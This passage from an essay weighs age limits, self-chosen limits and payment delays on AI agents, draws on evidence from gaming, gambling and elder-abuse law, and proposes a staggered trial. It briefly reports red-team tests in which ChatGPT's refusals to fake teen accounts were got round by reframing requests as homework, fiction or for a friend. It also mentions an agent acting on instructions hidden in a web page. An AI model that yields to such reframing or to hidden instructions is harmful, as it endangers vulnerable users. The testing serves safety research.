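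Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) goes further by requiring governments to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, give them access to the support they need to exercise it, and protect their equal right to control their own finances. Helping people make their own decisions in this way is called supported decision-making. The committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that it should entirely replace making decisions on someone else's behalf. Many governments don't accept that reading, and the Mental Capacity Act still allows others to decide in the best interests of a person who lacks capacity.

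A good agent could be a form of support. It can put a tenancy agreement into plain words, list the options and remind someone what he decided last week. Excluding disabled people "for their safety" could therefore take away help that Article 12 is meant to secure. But the convention also calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and an agent that earns a commission on a purchase has a conflict of interest when it helps someone decide whether to buy.

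The dignity of risk is also limited to risks that people choose to take. If a user's agent tries to make a payment because of instructions hidden in a web page, the user hasn't chosen that payment, and blocking it doesn't insult him. The hardest case is someone in a severe manic episode who insists on giving away his savings. The committee would look for the best interpretation of his will and preferences, which in practice may mean following what he said when he was well.

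### Why children are different, and 17-year-olds less so

Mill puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with an adult, but reverses it for children. A seven-year-old can't understand a subscription that renews every month, so someone has to decide for her. Age limits also have an unusual advantage in fairness. Unlike a rule that restricts people with bipolar disorder, a rule that restricts minors treats people equally over a whole lifetime, as long as it stays in place, because everyone is under 18 for the same number of years.

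Much of this argument weakens by age 17. Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, and reported in 2019 that the ability to reason reached adult levels at around 16, while self-restraint and resistance to pressure kept developing past 18. A 17-year-old comparing laptops on a quiet afternoon may therefore choose as well as her parents would, but she is more likely to choose badly when friends are urging her to buy festival tickets late at night.

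These findings suggest that a delay suits a 17-year-old better than a ban, because it lets her decide when she is calmer. English law already treats her as partly adult. The Mental Capacity Act generally applies from 16, and people of that age can consent to their own medical treatment. If she has a job and a bank card, refusing her an agent protects money she can already spend in shops.

Making young people wait also delays their chance to learn by making choices. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope counts the developmental value of choice among the strongest standard objections to hard paternalism. Someone who has never managed an agent's spending will have to learn at 18, possibly in the same month that she leaves home and her parents' alerts stop. A provider could instead let 16- and 17-year-olds spend up to £50 a month through an agent and raise the limit later.

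The best argument for a single cut-off at 18 is the practical one that it is predictable and companies don't have to judge each teenager's maturity, which would be intrusive and often wrong. Xu and colleagues' worry about children's idea of a relationship also supports limits on romantic or flattering conversation with 17-year-olds, but it has little bearing on whether they should be able to use an agent to renew a bus pass.

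### Limits people choose for themselves

When users choose a limit themselves, most of the paternalism objection disappears because they have consented. Many of the fairness problems disappear too, because no system has to guess who is vulnerable, so nobody is restricted by mistake, and users decide which of their habits need attention.

A customer's choice to accept a restriction has to be genuine. If a provider tells her to accept a spending cap or lose her account, it has imposed the cap. The cap may also be imposed if her son sets it up on her phone and she goes along with it to avoid a quarrel. A provider could check by asking her again a week later, when she is alone.

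A harder problem arises when the user later objects. Suppose a man tells his agent in March not to place bets for him for a year, then orders it in June to bet £200. Philosophers call the earlier instruction a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. On Feinberg's view, as Arneson explains it, the power to run one's own life includes the power to make commitments, so the man's voluntary choice in March may bind him in June.

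The reasoning doesn't work in the other direction. Arneson's example is young smokers who know that older people tend to regret the habit. If they smoke voluntarily, Feinberg wouldn't let anyone stop them for the sake of their older selves. So if a user never asked for a restriction, a provider can't defend it by predicting that the user will be grateful later.

Even a voluntary commitment has limits. Mill argued that people shouldn't be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Blocking one agent from placing a user's bets for a year is nothing like slavery, but an irrevocable instruction that gave control of all the user's money to a relative would come closer. Self-exclusions should therefore cover a specific activity and have an end date.

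A delay can resolve many of the remaining conflicts without the provider having to decide which of a user's requests reflects what he really wants. If a man who asked for a limit on his betting can cancel it with three days' notice, an urge to bet will often pass before the limit ends. If he still wants to cancel after three days, he has more likely changed his mind.

The delay before a limit ends has to outlast the state of mind it guards against. Three days is long enough to outlast an impulse or a scam call, but a manic episode can last for weeks. Someone with bipolar disorder might instead name a person who must agree before the limit ends. She would be giving that person power over her, so she should also decide in advance how long that power lasts and who can overrule them.

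Waiting doesn't help with dementia, because the person won't return to their earlier self. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes people formed while competent should govern their later care. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should attend to the person as they are now, whose interests may have changed. Suppose a man once told his agent to give no more than £20 a month to charity. He now has dementia and enjoys sending £5 to a donkey sanctuary every few days, which comes to about £50 a month. If he can afford it, Dresser's view seems better, because he presumably set the limit to keep himself out of trouble, not to deprive himself of a harmless pleasure. His earlier instruction would deserve more weight if he had given it after a fraudster posing as a charity took his savings.

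### When each objection succeeds

None of these objections defeats every targeted restriction. Each depends on facts about the restriction and the people it affects.

| Objection | It succeeds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The provider judges people by their group | Better evidence about the individual is available without much extra monitoring, or members can't show that the rule is wrong about them | A bank removes the payment tool at 75 from customers whose safe payment history it already holds |
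| Errors fall on some groups more than others | The gap is large, and the provider hasn't measured it or could reduce it | A face check repeatedly locks out young women from one region, and the provider offers no other method |
| People lose a service they can't replace | They need the feature more than others do, and get nothing in its place | A blind user loses his shopping agent and has to use an inaccessible website |
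| People must reveal private facts, or carry a label | The facts are more sensitive than the restriction warrants, or a question about needs would have been enough | A user needs a psychiatrist's letter to restore a £50 spending limit |
| The restriction is paternalistic | A competent adult understands the risk and chooses freely, the harm would fall mainly on them, and the interference is more than slight | An agent refuses to buy the £2,000 guitar after its owner has confirmed the order twice |
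| A self-chosen limit binds a later self who objects | The user agreed under pressure, the limit has no end, or the objection reflects a lasting change of mind | A man who stopped gambling ten years ago still can't remove the block |

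## Do targeted restrictions reduce harm?

As of early December 2026, no published study has measured whether a restriction on an AI product reduced harm to the people it covers. Researchers have mostly checked whether restrictions work as designed, because that is much easier.

A restriction can work as designed without reducing harm. Suppose a provider removes the checkout tool from teenagers' agents. A tester can confirm in an hour that the tool is gone, but it takes longer to learn whether teenagers buy less, because some will shop on websites or use a parent's account. Even if they do buy less, harm falls only if they give up purchases that would have left them short of money or that they would have regretted.

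There is good evidence on how targeted restrictions on AI products function, a little on how people react to them, and none on whether they reduce harm. Evidence on behaviour is better for restrictions in gaming, pornography, social media, gambling and finance, and one of these fields also has evidence on something close to harm.

### Tests of ChatGPT's teen accounts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls. Its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and entered 20 prompts from each (*Fake Friend*, 2025). ChatGPT wrote a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes and suicide notes within 72. When it refused, the researchers could usually get an answer by claiming the request was for a friend or a presentation. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours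 of these conversations, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

The group's best-known figure, that 53% of responses were harmful, came from a separate test. The researchers sent the same 60 prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's developer interface and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. This test didn't use teen accounts, so the figure applies to the underlying model and can't serve as a baseline for later tests of teen accounts.

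Two more tests came before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. TechRepublic reported that in November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute tried OpenAI's first parental controls on a simulated teen account and found delayed enforcement, risky content and weaknesses involving in-chat purchases. In March 2026, the Center and CNN reported that eight of ten popular chatbots helped users posing as teenagers plan violent attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

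The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* is the only real before-and-after comparison. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August 2026, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18. The two rounds totaled more than 4,000 prompts.

Some protections held. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and it encouraged teenagers more often to talk to a trusted adult. But Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, the institute's own account of the work, that other measures got worse. On prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as calling for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its responses before the launch and 23% afterwards. It also became less likely to direct users to a specific professional for medical or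 mental health care, with the rate dropping from 68% to 58%.

The teen mode may not have caused these declines, since OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the same weeks. A similar ten-point fall in hotline mentions for adults would suggest another cause, but the published results include no adult accounts tested at both times. It is also unclear whether teenagers were worse off overall, because ChatGPT mentioned trusted adults more often as it mentioned hotlines less. Teenagers with a supportive relative may do better with that suggestion, though those whose family is the problem may need a hotline. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, told NPR that answers in crisis situations had generally become shorter and better in substance (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

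The parental alerts did badly. Testers discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour on newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. The wider testing produced four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI objected that linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. The delay may explain some of the missing alerts, but it would also affect a parent who links an account because she is worried that night.

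The institute also opened accounts with adult birthdates and, over a week, sent about 1,000 prompts that mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. OpenAI's age prediction never moved these accounts into the teen mode, even after the testers wrote that they were 13, so the accounts never received the teen protections. Age prediction may work better on accounts with a longer history.

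The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The institute takes money from the technology industry, including from companies whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial independence.

In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published another test, on teen accounts. Its researchers registered four accounts for 13-year-olds, in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada, and sent ChatGPT 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 41% of the responses harmful, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). When they reworded the requests that ChatGPT had first handled safely, for example as homework or fiction, the share rose to 82%.

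These percentages imply that about 49 of the 120 prompts produced a harmful answer at first. Rewording drew harmful answers from about 49 more, or roughly seven in ten of the 71 or so prompts that had been handled safely. The effect of rewording matters because a determined teenager will try again. The 41% better represents a teenager who asks once, in distress and without planning to trick the system.

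The researchers counted a response as harmful if it contained information that could enable harm, even when it also included a warning or a crisis hotline. That standard is defensible but stricter than many readers would assume. The group also has a stake in the result, since it says its 2025 research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm.

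The four linked parent accounts received three alerts, all about suicide or self-harm. Two went to the Irish parent, one to the British parent, and none to the American or Canadian parents. No alert mentioned eating disorders, although OpenAI had added alerts for them in August and half of ChatGPT's responses on that subject were harmful.

In these tests, ChatGPT for Teens stopped 59% of dangerous first requests, which may prevent some harm, and its block on sexual roleplay held, which is useful. But the testers were posing as children, so the tests can't show what real children do with an answer or where they go after a refusal. The published results also concern what ChatGPT tells teenagers much more than what it does for them as an agent.

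### What happened when Character.AI cut off minors

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. This should have been a good opportunity to measure behaviour and harm, because the change was large and had a known date. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that some teenagers had been spending as long as seven hours a day on the service. But nobody has published data on whether the teenagers affected by the change slept more, saw more of their friends or opened an account with a competitor.

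Before the cut-off, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that losing the chatbots could itself put some young people at risk of self-harm, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* also noted that the company was taking care to phase in the ban. Two studies from September 2026 suggest that the professor's concern was reasonable, though neither can show how many teenagers it applied to.

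*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 occasions on which a company shut down, changed or restricted an AI companion, including Character.AI's limits on minors. For 19 of these events, the study analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the event to 14 days after it. It used three unaffected Reddit communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to allow for changes in the general mood.

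Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose as soon as a disruption began. On several measures, the increases were larger when the disruption removed the features that sustained the relationship or when the company gave users little help with the transition.

These results are averages over many events, most of which affected adults, so they don't show the effect of an age limit. The researchers also counted most types of change as a disruption only if users had a documented negative reaction, which makes an average rise in distress more likely. Two weeks is too short to show whether people recovered or ended up better off. Because the data come from posts, part of the increase could reflect upset people posting more while contented ones stayed silent.

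Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied what teenagers write about companion chatbots. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, filtered them by keyword, and used an AI model to pick out those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. They then sorted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts into 53 topics.

In a check of 1,000 posts, the age classifier was right for 90.8%, though nobody verified any author's age. About 95% of its teenage labels were correct, but it found only 74% of the teenage posts. It relied on clues such as mentions of exams and parents, so it would tend to miss teenagers who write only about the chatbot.

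Some of these users supported limits, including one who wanted platforms to set sensible ones for younger users and block sexual material. Others objected that companies acted as if teenagers used the apps only for sexual content, and so also removed comfort and creative play. One user said an app had helped their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Users also asked for alternatives and time to adjust. One had left a platform after it asked for a face scan.

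The study's keywords favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so it can't show what share of teenagers support limits or suffered when they lost access. It does show that some teenagers had each reaction, and some had both. Some posts also hint that restricted users find other ways to keep chatting. One user moved old conversations to another account to keep the same characters, and another used an AI coding tool to build a replacement service because they found waiting for access unbearable. But a third user wrote that a character recreated elsewhere wouldn't feel like the same companion.

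An agent with years of a user's email and a record of her preferred pharmacy is harder to replace than a website, so fewer users might leave if their access is restricted. For the same reason, taking the agent away suddenly could do more damage.

### Limits on playing games

China has the strictest national limits on gaming. From November 2019, it let under-18s play online games for up to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) compared play before and after the rule, using more than seven billion hours of records from tens of thousands of games.

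Heavy play didn't fall after the rule took effect. In any given week, an account was 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily as before. The researchers didn't interpret this as a real increase because they had decided in advance to treat only a change by a factor of two as meaningful.

The study's main weakness is that its records didn't include players' ages. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rule halved heavy play among them, the total would fall by only 10%, and a rise among adults could hide that. The study therefore makes a large effect on overall gaming implausible, but it can't rule out a useful effect on children. It also covers only the 2019 rule, not the much tighter 2021 rule, which allowed minors one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays. A Chinese industry body reported in 2022 that over three-quarters of minors were playing for less than three hours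 a week, but the industry had a strong incentive to report success.

The records couldn't show displacement either, because when a child logs in with his grandmother's identity number, his play is recorded as hers.

South Korea banned under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. from November 2011. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys of school students to look for changes after the ban. It concluded that the effect on internet use in the targeted group was too small to matter in practice. The ban didn't apply to most mobile games, and young people were moving to phones anyway. South Korea's parliament voted to abolish the ban in 2021.

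The main lesson for AI agents is that users can switch to whatever a restriction doesn't cover. A night-time block on ChatGPT leaves every other chatbot available, just as the Korean ban left phones available. Time limits also suit chatbots better than agents, so these studies are more relevant to quiet hours than to limits on what agents can buy or send.

### Age checks on pornography and social media

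When American states began requiring pornography sites to check ages, the largest site, Pornhub, blocked visitors from most of those states instead of asking for ID. Some of its rivals ignored the laws. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, comparing Google searches in states with such a law to searches in a mix of states without one, weighted to match the earlier search trend.

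Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were down 51%. Searches for a large site that didn't comply were up about 48%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state, were up about 24%. These percentages have different starting points, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how many people stopped watching pornography.

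Search data don't show users' ages. The laws aim to keep out minors, but most of the people searching were presumably adults who didn't want to upload an ID or found the site blocked. A law could in principle stop many 12-year-olds from stumbling on pornography while adults went elsewhere, and the search figures would look much the same. The data do show that many users move when some providers comply and others don't. They may move to sites with less moderation, and an AI company should worry about the same outcome if it asks for ID and its competitors don't.

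Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s covers the main platforms at once, which should make it harder for children to switch from one to another. The government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts since the ban began in December 2025. Meta alone had blocked more than 750,000 by August, according to TechRepublic.

These totals show that companies acted, though they are often quoted as evidence of success. One child may have held several accounts, and some children will have opened new ones with a false age. Children can still watch much of the material without logging in, but they then lose any protections attached to a teen account. The regulator, eSafety, has set up a study that will follow several thousand children and their families for at least two years and look at outcomes such as sleep and mental health. A comparison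 group will be hard to find because the ban started everywhere in Australia on the same day.

A provider that introduces an age rule for its agent could avoid that problem by not starting everywhere at once.

### Gambling limits that people choose

Gambling has the longest record of self-exclusion. In Missouri, people could ask the state to ban them from its casinos. Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *One Decade of Self Exclusion*, interviewed 113 of them four to ten years later. Most were gambling less and had fewer problems with it. Yet half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino had succeeded at least once. The researchers concluded that people benefited more from signing up than from enforcement.

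Sweden's national self-exclusion scheme covers every licensed gambling company, but companies without a Swedish licence don't have to check the register. In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) surveyed online gamblers in Sweden. Of those who had excluded themselves, 38% said they had gambled during the exclusion, most often at online casinos. The other 62% reported no gambling in that time, though some may not have admitted it.

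Many UK banks offer another form of self-restriction by letting customers block card payments to gambling companies and making them wait, often 48 hours or more, to remove the block. The block depends on the merchant's category code, so it can miss bets paid for by bank transfer or through an account at another bank. Banks can count how many customers turn it on, but this doesn't show whether those customers gamble less overall.

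This kind of block would be easy to apply to an AI agent. The provider could stop the agent from opening or paying gambling sites, and the user would choose the waiting period. However, if the user can still reach the same casino on his phone, the block only takes away the agent's help.

### Why people who exclude themselves are different

Two features of the people who sign up to exclude themselves make it misleading to compare them before and after and credit the restriction with all of the improvement.

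People who ask a casino to ban them have already decided to change. They may also hand their bank cards to a spouse, join a support group and stop seeing the friends they gambled with, so they might have gambled less even without the ban.

Gamblers also tend to exclude themselves after especially heavy losses. Suppose a man who usually loses about £600 a month loses £2,000 in March and then excludes himself. In April he loses £700 on unlicensed sites. His losses have fallen by £1,300, but most of that fall would probably have happened anyway through regression to the mean, because March was unusually bad.

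Comparing self-excluders with other gamblers can make an effective restriction look ineffective. Self-excluders usually have more serious problems, so they may still gamble more than other customers even after a restriction has helped them.

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a limit from the traits of the people who choose to set one. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned 4,328 new customers of an online gambling site to receive either a prompt to set a deposit limit, at one of three moments, or no prompt. Many more of the prompted customers set a limit, but over the next 90 days the prompted groups lost about as much money as the unprompted group.

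So a limit that seems to work for people who look for it may do little for people who accept it because they were prompted on screen. The customers chose their own limits, and many probably chose one they would never reach. An AI provider that invites everyone to set a monthly cap on their agent's spending should expect similarly little effect, unless it suggests a figure low enough to restrict spending.

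Limits that people choose for themselves can also work in randomized trials. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered randomly chosen customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had set. Only 28% opened one, but after a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. That comparison includes the people who declined, so the difference can't be explained by those who accepted being keener to save.

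### Delays on suspicious payments

The most direct evidence on harm comes from American laws on the financial abuse of older people. From the mid-2010s, many states passed laws, similar to FINRA's Rule 2165, that let brokerage firms and investment advisers report suspected exploitation and delay a payment. Because states adopted these laws at different times, *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) could compare places where a law had just started with places that didn't yet have one.

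Suspected cases of elder financial abuse fell by about 4% to 6%, based on reports that financial firms file with the US Treasury. A law that tells staff to watch for abuse should, if anything, lead them to report more of it, so the decline probably reflects a real fall in abuse. The obvious explanation is deterrence, since people are less likely to try to take an older relative's savings if the relative's adviser can stop the transfer.

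A 5% fall leaves most of the suspected abuse in place. The law may still be worthwhile because it places no burden on most older customers, who keep their accounts and notice it only if a firm delays one of their payments.

The reports can't show how many abusers switched to taking cash, gift cards or an older person's house, or how many legitimate payments the firms delayed.

This evidence carries over to agents better than any other from outside AI, because the harm, an unwanted payment, and the remedy are both the same. The main difference is that an adviser may have known a client for 20 years and can hear that something is wrong when the client calls, while a provider's software would have to detect it from an instruction and a payee's name. But the software can check every payment the agent makes, including those too small for an adviser to look at.

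### Imposed or chosen, ban or delay

The table arranges the evidence by who chose the limit and how much it takes away.

| | Ban on an activity | Delay or extra step |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed by a government or company | Gaming limits in China and South Korea had little or no visible effect on play. American age checks sent many searches to other pornography sites. | American laws allowing holds on suspicious payments reduced suspected elder abuse by about 4% to 6%. |
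| Chosen by the user | Most self-excluded gamblers report gambling less, but 38% in a Swedish survey had gambled during the exclusion. | A pause before opening an app led users to turn back about a third of the time. |

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) studied a tool that makes users wait a few seconds before opening an app such as Instagram, and then asks whether they still want to. Over six weeks, 280 users gave up on 36% of their attempts. All of them had installed one sec themselves, so the same pause might merely irritate people who had it forced on them.

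Delays appear to work better than bans, but the difference could come from the activities being restricted. The delays in the table apply to payments and phone habits, whereas the bans apply to gaming, pornography and gambling, which some people want very badly. The studies also measure different outcomes, from hours of play to reports of abuse, and nobody has randomly assigned people to a ban or a delay on the same activity.

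The results may depend more on whether the person under the restriction wants to get round it. A 14-year-old in Seoul who wanted to keep playing after midnight looked for a way to do it. An 80-year-old whose adviser puts a payment to a swindler on hold has no reason to look for another way to send it once she understands what has happened. The same distinction should apply to AI agents. Few users will leave because of holds that catch scams, hidden instructions and an agent's own mistakes, since these protect them from things they don't want. More will look for another product if an agent limits romantic chat or impulse shopping, because those limits block something they want at that moment.

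Letting users set their own limits helps with this kind of conflict, because a user who chose a limit on her shopping has a reason to keep it. However, people who see no problem won't set limits, and offering them to everyone may change very little, as in the deposit-limit trial. Imposed limits reach those people but lead to the most evasion. A delay is a reasonable compromise because it inconveniences users so little that switching products is hardly worth the trouble.

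A company that bans a group of users can still limit the distress the ban causes. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which users who were warned that a conversation with an AI would end felt less loss than users whose conversation ended suddenly. The warning made a bigger difference for the most attached users. Distress was also higher after changes that came with little support. Together, these findings suggest that giving notice, letting users save their conversations and telling them where else to find help would reduce the harm a ban adds, though these steps wouldn't make the ban more effective at preventing the original harm.

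### A trial that a provider could run

A provider could learn more from introducing one restriction to randomly chosen groups at different times than from all this indirect evidence. For example, a provider that lets 16- and 17-year-olds buy things through its agent could use this method to test whether a 24-hour hold on purchases above £30 would protect them.

The study randomly divides 48,000 teenagers' accounts into four groups of 12,000. No group has the hold in the first month. The first group gets it at the start of month 2, the second in month 4, the third in month 6 and the last in month 8. In month 3, for example, 12,000 teenagers have the hold and 36,000 similar teenagers don't. Any difference between them is unlikely to come from Christmas, a new model or a change in the news, because those affect all four groups.

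Many companies already release features gradually. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT for Teens, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If a company randomizes the order in which users get a feature and records that order, the rollout becomes an experiment with little extra effort.

Before the first group starts, the provider publishes what it will measure:

- **Function:** the share of purchases above £30 that the system really holds.
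- **Behaviour:** how much each teenager spends through the agent, and how many held purchases they cancel.
- **Harm:** the share who say, in a short monthly survey, that something they bought in the past month left them without money for something they needed.
- **Burden:** how often a hold made someone miss a ticket, a discount or a deadline.

A provider testing a targeted restriction should name harm as the main outcome in advance. If it tracks a dozen measures, one will probably improve by chance, and the provider might be tempted to announce that one.

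The survey covers everything the teenager bought, wherever they bought it, so it already counts spending that shifts away from the agent. To see where that spending goes, the provider could invite 2,000 volunteers from all four groups to share, with a parent's consent, their bank records and a list of the other AI products they use. Suppose the hold cuts average monthly spending through the agent from £40 to £25, while spending on ordinary websites rises by £12. The provider's own data would show a fall of £15, but the teenagers would have saved only £3 a month on average.

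The trial also has to be large enough to detect the hold's effect. If 4% of teenagers report the harm in a typical month and the hold reduces that to 3%, the researchers need about 5,300 survey replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of each group answers, 12,000 accounts per group would be enough. The researchers should compare teenagers by the group they were assigned to, including those who stop using the agent. Excluding those who stop would make the hold look better by removing the teenagers it had driven away.

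Studies of rarer harms need far more people. OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Detecting a one-quarter drop in that rate would take about 146,000 people in each group. A service with a billion users has enough people, but the rate could also fall because users stopped mentioning suicidal thoughts to avoid a restriction. Since it would be wrong to withhold a helpline banner from a comparison group, a provider could instead compare two kinds of help, such as a banner and an offer to connect the user to a person, and ask those who agree to a follow-up whether they got support.

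Outside researchers should hold the data and publish the result whatever it is, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. Teenagers and their parents should know that a trial is under way, though not necessarily when their own group will start. The provider should also follow adults its age check mistakes for 17-year-olds, since they face the delay without needing the protection. Before the first hold begins, the provider should write down the smallest benefit that would justify keeping the restriction.
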